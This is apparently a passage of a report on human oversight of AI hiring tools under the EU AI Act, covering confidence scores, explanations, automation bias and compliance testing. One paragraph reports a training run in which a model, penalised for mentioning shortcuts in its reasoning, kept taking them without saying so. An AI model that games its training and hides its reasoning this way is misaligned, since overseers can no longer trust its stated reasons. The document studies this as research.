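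Even a calibrated confidence score has limited use for finding errors. If 50 rejections each carry 80 per cent confidence, about ten are wrong, but the score doesn't show which ten. Palod and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's reliability but, for this reason, didn't make their decisions more accurate. The scores can still help the recruiter decide which files to open first. Schnurr considers a measure of uncertainty a reasonable alternative to unreliable explanations.

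Conformal prediction turns the probabilities into a set of possible answers with a guaranteed limit on the error rate. Suppose the provider has 99 past applications it did not use for training, each with a decision (invite, reserve list or reject) that the chain accepts as right. For each application, the provider subtracts the model's probability for the right answer from 1, then sorts the 99 results from smallest to largest. For an error rate of at most 10 per cent, it takes the result at position (99 + 1) × 0.9, which is the 90th. If that result is 0.7, the set for a new applicant contains every answer the model gives a probability of at least 0.3.

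Suppose the model gives the stockroom manager probabilities of 0.25 for "invite", 0.35 for "reserve list" and 0.40 for "reject". The recruiter sees "reserve list" and "reject", and so knows that the model's output does not single out one outcome. A larger set of outcomes means more doubt, which most people can grasp faster than a probability.

The guarantee holds only if new applicants resemble past ones, and only on average. If 100 of 1,000 applicants have a career break, the set could miss the right answer for 55 of them and for 45 of the other 900. Those 100 errors in 1,000 would meet the guarantee, but more than half of the applicants with a career break would get a set without the right answer. The provider can calibrate each group separately if it has enough cases. Calibration cannot fix unfairness in the past decisions, because the method treats those decisions as correct.

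### Written reasons

If the hiring system uses a language model, it can give its reasons in plain sentences. Some models produce a reasoning trace, which is working text that comes before the answer, and a provider can also have a model write a justification afterwards. The recruiter may be unable to tell which kind is on the screen, and neither is necessarily a true account of how the model reached its answer. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries of the traces. They also cite a study in which people trusted unfaithful explanations as much as faithful ones when they saw each alone.

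Training can widen the gap between a model's stated reasons and its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google uses this case to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The provider of a hiring system could make the same mistake with good intentions. If it penalised every mention of a career break, the reasons on the recruiter's screen might stop mentioning career breaks while the scores stayed the same.

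### Using an interpretable model instead

A provider can avoid reconstructing reasons by choosing a model that people can read directly. The hiring system could add four points for each year of warehouse work and subtract five for each year out of employment. The chain would then see the penalty for career breaks before the first application arrived, and could object to it.

Schnurr describes three levels of such interpretability. At the lowest, users can follow the procedure from input to output. At the next, they can also understand every part of the model. At the highest, they can work through the whole model in their heads, which would be possible with a points table of six lines but not one of 600.

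The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate. Schnurr thinks some loss is unavoidable where the pattern itself is complex, though he cites researchers who dispute a general trade-off. The loss is often small for tabular data and larger for text or video. He also mentions an experiment in which some interpretable models were worse than opaque ones at helping people understand the output.

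A provider could split the task of scoring CVs. An opaque model would extract years of experience, licences and dates from the text, and a points table would calculate the score. The recruiter could check each extracted fact against the CV and each point against the table. Warehouse recruitment depends on a fairly small number of facts, so a provider should at least test this design before arguing that it needs an opaque model for the scoring itself.

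### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Early results on whether explanations help people oversee AI were discouraging. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI whether or not it was right. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. Showing explanations made no significant difference. These experiments predate today's reasoning models, whose explanations are far more fluent.

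*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with different kinds of AI support. Those who saw a language model's reasons agreed with 89.2 per cent of its correct answers and answered correctly on 47.5 per cent of the questions it got wrong. The figures were 62.5 and 27.5 per cent for those who saw only the answer, and 55.0 and 35.0 per cent for those who saw probabilities. Judging from the overall accuracy figures, the AI was right on 60 per cent of the questions. People who saw its reasons scored 72.5 per cent, although they still let more than half of its errors through, and every other group scored below the AI's own 60 per cent.

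Palod and colleagues tested people who could not check an AI's answers themselves. They assigned 25 high school graduates to each of five conditions and gave everyone eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The AI had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned a bonus for being right. The third column shows the share of wrong answers they rejected, calculated from the published figures.

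| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Judgements right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | about 47% | 53.8% |
| Reasons in favour | 75.0% | about 42% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 64.6% | about 48% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76.0% | about 45% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | about 53% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people's ability to tell right from wrong answers, measured by d′, was about 0.5 when they saw arguments for and against the answer, about 0.6 when they saw the full trace, and 0.2 when they saw the answer alone. These figures do not quite support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments improved this ability. The trace mainly made people accept more correct answers, while the two-sided arguments also made them reject more wrong ones. With 25 people per group,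 differences of a few points could be due to chance. The two-sided arguments still look like the better choice for oversight, because its purpose is to catch wrong outputs.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld proposed in 2023 that explanations help only as far as they let a person verify the AI's answer. The two experiments fit this fairly well. An LSAT question contains the text needed to check a reason, and reasons helped people catch errors on these questions. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, most participants could not do this checking, and participants missed more errors with one-sided reasons than with none. Traces and their summaries also seemed most helpful to participants who were familiar with a problem.

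Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, though. On the same LSAT questions, participants given expert explanations recovered from only 36.2 per cent of the wrong answers. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment on spotting deceptive texts and found that even randomly highlighted words improved people's decisions. Random highlights carry no information about the model, so they may simply have made people read more carefully. Other people may not read explanations at all. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) started from the assumption that participants would study every explanation in detail, and found that they did not.

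The evidence is weaker still for tasks without a clear right answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that in fact-checking, highlighted words have had little effect on how well people judge claims, but can lead them to follow demonstrably wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues, discussing the limits of explainability, cite a personnel selection experiment by Cecil and colleagues (2024) in which explanations did not offset the harm from incorrect AI advice.

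This favours explanations that point the recruiter to something in the file. The recruiter can check "No forklift licence found" in seconds if it links to the page where licences appear. "Low expected reliability" gives the recruiter nothing to compare with the CV, however well the provider has calculated it.

### Monitoring outcomes

The chain can also look for unfairness by comparing results across groups, without explaining any score. Suppose the system invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's selection rate is then 75 per cent of the men's. A common American rule of thumb treats anything below 80 per cent as a warning sign, so the dashboard turns red. With groups this small, though, one more invitation to a woman would make the rates equal.

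With numbers this small, the alarm means little. Inviting seven of the 20 applicants at random would give women three or fewer invitations exactly half the time. If the system invites 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, the ratio is again 75 per cent, but chance would produce such a gap less than once in 100,000 draws. Women would need 20 more invitations to reach the 80 per cent threshold and 100 more for equal rates. An interface that shows only the ratio makes these two situations look the same, so it should also show the counts and combine batches until there are enough applicants to judge.

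The chain may reject hundreds of people while it waits for the pattern to become clear. The comparison also requires data on applicants' sex, and it can't identify which women the system should have invited. Rates may differ because qualifications differ, and a system that rejects strong women and invites weaker ones can still produce equal rates. The AI Act does not set the 80 per cent threshold and, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* notes, gives no specific guidance on how much unequal treatment is unacceptable.

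### Three layers of oversight

A recruiter reviewing one batch of applications will struggle to spot a pattern across thousands. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight means dealing with individual outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight means reviewing results over days or weeks and making changes such as retraining the model. Compliance oversight means enforcing legal and contractual duties.

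One worked example is a system that scores recorded job interviews. One module transcribes the applicant's answers, and another calculates a suitability score from 0 to 100 per cent. Poor sound causes transcription errors, which are worse if English is not the applicant's first language, and these errors may lower the score.

| Layer | Who | What they monitor | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
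| Real-time | hiring manager | sound quality and transcription errors for each applicant | ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
| Systemic | technician | performance and fairness measures over time, by group | warn the others or stop the scoring module |
| Compliance | compliance officer | whether reported problems are fairness issues | warn the others, stop the module and propose remedies |

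None of these people needs to see inside the scoring model. The hiring manager's warning is about the quality of the input, which a person can check by listening to the recording. But calculating the exact transcription error rate requires a correct transcript to compare against, so in live use the tool would have to estimate the rate.

In an air traffic control example, Gaube and colleagues assign logs of intermediate calculations, incident replay and interpretability tools to the systemic layer. Feature attributions may be more useful there than on the recruiter's screen. A technician can run SHAP on thousands of applications, check whether career breaks repeatedly lower the score, and then change the breaks in test CVs to confirm the effect. The recruiter has a few minutes per file and cannot test the attribution chart.

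In the warehouse case, the recruiter would pass on the result of three women and four men without acting on the ratio. The technician would combine it with the results from earlier batches, and the compliance officer would decide whether the combined gap requires the chain to stop the system. The rejection letters have to wait for that decision, but the recruiter must be able to correct an individual score in the meantime.

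## Automation bias and the limits of interface design

A recruiter who can correct a score may never look for a reason to. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, quotes a standard definition of automation bias that covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, as when the recruiter overlooks the lost column of a CV that carries no warning. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, as when the recruiter rejects the stockroom manager because she scored 41, although her file shows ten years of relevant work.

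### How over-reliance arises

Over-reliance often begins as a sensible use of time. Suppose that a recruiter needs ten minutes to read an application carefully, and that a careful reading always reveals any error in the system's score. If the system scores 80 per cent of applicants correctly, the recruiter finds an error every 50 minutes on average. If it scores 98 per cent correctly, finding one takes more than eight hours on average. A recruiter with other work waiting then has good reason to read less closely, but an applicant with a wrong score still needs the check just as much.

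Automation bias also grows each time the recruiter accepts a score without checking it and nothing seems to go wrong, because doing so again becomes easier. Few hiring mistakes are visible, since the chain never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in a 1983 paper, which the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) quotes at length. A company automates a task because the machine does it better than a person, then asks a person to check that the machine is doing it well. Bainbridge called this checking an "impossible task". Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, adds that people lose the ability to oversee a system precisely when it works well.

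### What experiments have measured

The most quoted recent figure comes from a crossover study by Wang and colleagues (2023). Forty clinicians checked the same 200 knee MRI scans for a torn ligament twice, at least two weeks apart, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without. With the AI, they made 290 mistakes in 8,000 readings. Wang and colleagues counted 132 of those mistakes (45.5 per cent) as automation bias, because the clinician was right without the AI but wrong after seeing its incorrect diagnosis.

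The percentage describes the mistakes that remained after the AI had raised average accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent and corrected 833 readings. It does not measure how often wrong advice misled people. When the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right without it, the clinician switched to the wrong answer in roughly a quarter of cases. Some of those switches were probably ordinary inconsistency, since clinicians also moved from a wrong answer to the right one in about 60 readings despite wrong advice.

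Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, takes the 45.5 per cent as a case of Article 14(4)(b) failing, but the study cannot establish this because all the clinicians were warned, leaving no unwarned group for comparison. Still, the results give little support for relying on awareness. Before the test, Wang and colleagues told the clinicians not to trust the AI fully, especially at low confidence, and showed them examples of its mistakes. Wrong advice nevertheless misled them most often when the screen showed a confidence of only 25 per cent. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them.

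Experience helps, but not enough. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the share of mammograms that they rated correctly:

| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
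|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The review warns against carrying these figures over to practice, since the AI was simulated and wrong unusually often.

A small study from July 2026 also recorded where people looked. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes how Yan Chen's team had ten readers examine 60 cases, first alone and six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. For cancers that the tool failed to mark, the median share that readers caught fell from 71 to 39 per cent. Readers also fixated on the images slightly less often, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. On healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, they made fewer mistakes than they had alone. The change in gaze looks too small to explain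 the whole fall in detection, so readers may also have judged what they saw differently. The result is a reason to be careful with warnings on the hiring screen, because highlighting doubtful scores may lead the recruiter to look less closely at the others.

There is less evidence from hiring itself. *Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023) found that how thoroughly people verified an AI's preselection of applicants affected the quality of their decisions, and concluded that both the technology and the organisation matter. The EDPS describes field experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow an AI built to reduce bias than one that was not, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness. A recruiter who puts the company first may already have noticed the unfair score,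 in which case a display that draws attention to it would not change the outcome.

### Remedies on the screen

Cognitive forcing functions are design measures that interrupt automatic acceptance of an AI's answer. The idea came from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. The software might impose a wait, require users to make a judgement before they see the AI's answer, or ask them why that answer could be wrong. Buçinca and colleagues showed in 2021 that such measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people have often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

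Later results are less consistent. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* cites findings that forcing can worsen automation bias, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. A recruiter who has to dismiss the same pop-up 300 times a day will soon stop reading it.

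**A judgement first.** The provider could hide the score until the recruiter has noted an assessment, and then show it only if the two disagree. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested this arrangement on people comparing faces. The published shares give the following picture:

| Per 100 cases | AI advice wrong | AI advice correct |
|---|---|---|
| Person disagreed with the AI at first | 74 | 11 |
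| Then switched to the AI's answer | 12 | 6 |
| Kept their own answer | 62 | 4 |

People resisted most of the wrong advice, but they also rejected about 40 per cent of the correct advice they saw. Their overall performance did not differ significantly from that of people who received advice in the usual way. On these figures, showing the advice after a disagreement does more good than harm if the AI is wrong in fewer than about a third of cases. The drawback in recruitment is the time it takes. At two minutes each, first judgements on 500 applications take almost 17 hours, and the chain probably bought the system to save those hours.

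**Alternative or partial outputs.** Instead of one score, the screen could offer several possible assessments or only part of the AI's work. For example, the arguments for and against an answer that Palod and colleagues tested helped people reject somewhat more wrong answers. *AI Watchdog* reports that people relied less on incorrect answers when they saw partial AI solutions than when they saw no explanation, but complete solutions worked better still. It also cites a study in which users were better at checking and steering a data analysis when software split it into steps and assumptions they could edit. Similarly, the hiring system could recalculate the score after the recruiter edits the years of experience it extracted from a CV.

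Wang and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the AI had shown no diagnosis in the range where it misled clinicians more often than it corrected them. This would have affected 16 of the 200 scans. Misleading cases would have fallen from 132 to 77 and corrections from 833 to 806, but total mistakes would have fallen by only 25, to 265. The estimate is probably optimistic, because they chose and tested the range on the same readings.

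Another simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, found that withholding predictions helped when the person outperformed the model, but showing all of them worked better when the model outperformed the person. The chain would therefore need to know whether its recruiters or the system judge applicants more accurately, which is hard to establish without agreed right answers. Recruiters may also take a missing score for a bad one, in which case hiding it would harm the applicants it was meant to protect.

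Training people with deliberately wrong advice has many supporters. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, recommends it alongside an independent first assessment. But *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, which surveyed other reviews, found that they mostly recommend remedies without gathering the evidence on whether those remedies work.

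General training in AI does not make people immune to automation bias. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Those who received suggestions with planted errors did significantly worse than those who received suggestions without them. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse. A provider that relies on training should therefore compare trained recruiters with untrained ones before claiming that the training works.

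### What a duty of awareness requires

Article 14(4)(b) mentions none of these remedies and requires only awareness of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine what this wording can achieve. To their knowledge, the provision is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias, and the legislative history hardly explains why the drafters chose automation bias. The Act does not mention algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate.

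Article 14 places the duty on the provider, but automation bias also stems partly from tiredness, workload, accountability and the social environment at the deployer. The EDPS gives the example of Polish employment offices, which used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training. Some local managers also discouraged overrides or prohibited them, and a better interface would not have removed that prohibition.

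A provider may then treat the duty as a simple notification requirement. The software company could put "AI can make mistakes, please check" under every score and assume it has complied. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk of this. The denials of Wang's clinicians suggest that such a notice is weak because people can accept that an AI makes mistakes without noticing when they follow one.

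The duty may also lead providers to discourage reliance too strongly. Since the Act mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, a provider may find it safest to make the system present its results as doubtful. Any overcorrection would harm the deployer and the applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that legislators may have accepted this harm because they preferred human mistakes to a shift of power towards machines. That preference is harder to defend in recruitment, because a recruiter who overrides a fair score may bring back the discrimination that the chain hoped to reduce.

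Enforcement is also difficult. Awareness is a state of mind, so an authority would probably look for the bias itself, but one decision rarely proves it. A recruiter who rejected the stockroom manager may have relied on the score, or may have read the file and agreed. Repeating the process as an experiment would usually be too expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to depend on experts, who could examine the working conditions and the times recorded in the logs. If the recruiter closed 40 files in four minutes, the log would be fairly strong evidence of inattention. The experts would still face disputes over the right answer, for example when the provider and deployer measure fairness differently.

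Laux and Ruschemeier propose three changes. First, they would read the duty as requiring measures that make over-reliance less likely, because Article 14(1) demands effective oversight. Second, they would extend the duty to deployers, to the extent that deployers control the causes of over-reliance, through the training and support that Article 26(2) requires. Third, they want harmonised standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases. This would oblige companies to keep up with new findings without the Act having to be amended.

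The first proposal is the most contestable. Point (b) refers only to awareness, and a provider could object that legislators would have written "reduce" if they had meant it. Laux and Ruschemeier have the stronger argument about the provision's purpose, since awareness that changes nothing does not make oversight effective. They also suggest that the occurrence of bias could serve as evidence of a breach. Applied strictly, this would put almost every provider in breach, because experiments repeatedly find some over-reliance even among experts. A fairer test would be whether the provider's design reduces over-reliance compared with a plain screen, without increasing overcorrection by as much.

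Even full compliance with point (b) may not protect the chain under data protection law. In its SCHUFA judgment on credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether an automated result had been decisive for the final decision, even where a person formally had the power to decide. If the recruiter rejects nearly everyone scoring below 60 without reading their applications, the rejections could count as automated decisions under the GDPR, even if the screen displays warnings.

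### Institutions built on distrust

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Laux argues more broadly that AI oversight should assume that overseers are fallible and correct for this through the design of institutions. Democracies treat officials similarly, limiting and checking their power rather than relying on them to be wise and careful.

For the retail chain, having a second recruiter read rejected files each week fits this idea. The chain could also rotate the people who oversee the system and have someone outside the hiring department review the overrides. These measures usefully complement on-screen ones because they don't require the first recruiter to notice their own bias. However, they can also fail because of bias. The first recruiter's decision can sway the second as easily as the score can, so the interface has to hide both from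 the second recruiter. The chain also has to pay for the second reading.

### Testing for compliance

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), a position paper for a CHI conference workshop, describes two ways of checking whether a company meets Article 14. An auditor can work through a checklist, with items such as whether the person overseeing the system knows that people tend to overtrust AI. This takes few resources, but a company can tick every item and still have recruiters who miss most errors. Alternatively, researchers can observe people overseeing the system and count how many errors they detect and correct. This measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it takes time and expertise, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. It is also unclear how often a company would have to repeat the test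 after changes to the system or its staff.

One proposal is to combine checklists with experiments, using an experiment where a checklist gives no sufficiently clear result. This would miss an important case. The answer to whether a recruiter has received training on automation bias can be a clear yes even if the training had no effect. It would make more sense to decide based on risk, and to require an experiment for any system whose errors deprive people of jobs, even when the checklist results are clear.

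The draft standard prEN 18229-3 has clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it, so it may take up both approaches. DIN's published table of contents puts both clauses and the start of the next part on the same page. The two clauses therefore take up less than a page, which leaves little room for a test procedure. Companies may have to decide the number of participants, the planted errors and the pass mark themselves.

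A recent checklist for recruitment shows how far questions alone can go. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with an Italian bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the Act into 94 checklist items with 488 questions. The questions are for providers that build hiring systems on another company's language model. Six of them concern point (b):

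- which design choices reduce automation bias
- whether the system uses measures such as showing alternative outputs or revealing information step by step
- what information the person receives to counter the bias
- whether the interface supports effective oversight
- whether more than one person oversees each case, and what happens when they disagree
- whether these people know what automation bias could do to applicants

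These questions ask for much more than a notice, and the fifth comes close to Laux's institutional checks. But a provider can answer the fourth with a plain yes, and the third gives confidence scores and explanations as examples, although explanations can also lead people to accept wrong answers. Punzi and colleagues put their more demanding questions under Annex IV, which governs the technical documentation. They ask which tests show that people can detect anomalies and override the system, what evidence shows that the measures against over-reliance work, and how the provider reassesses oversight when the model, the data or the interface changes. The checklist has no pass mark, but a provider could not answer these questions properly without having run a test.

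In a simple test, the provider could give two groups of recruiters the same applications with planted errors, one group using a plain screen and the other using the new one. It could then compare how many of the errors each group catches and how often each flags an error where there is none. It could also record how much time the recruiters spend checking, as *The extended hollowed mind* proposes.

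The test is difficult to run because it must be large. Suppose recruiters accept 25 per cent of planted errors on the plain screen, and the provider hopes to reduce this to 15 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the provider needs about 250 planted errors per screen. If each recruiter reads 100 files containing ten errors, the test needs 25 recruiters per screen, or 50 in all, for about a working day each. In practice it would need more recruiters, because one recruiter's answers tend to resemble each other.

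Ten errors in 100 files may also keep recruiters more alert than usual. Two errors would be more realistic, but the provider would then need 125 recruiters per screen. Rare errors therefore make recruiters careless in daily work and also make this effect expensive to measure. Several providers could share the cost by testing common designs, though each would still have to check that the result holds for its own system.

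Workload also affects how well an interface supports oversight. An interface that works when a recruiter reviews 100 files a day may fail at a chain that gives its recruiter 300. The provider can state the tested workload in the instructions for use, but only the chain can keep the recruiter's workload within that limit.
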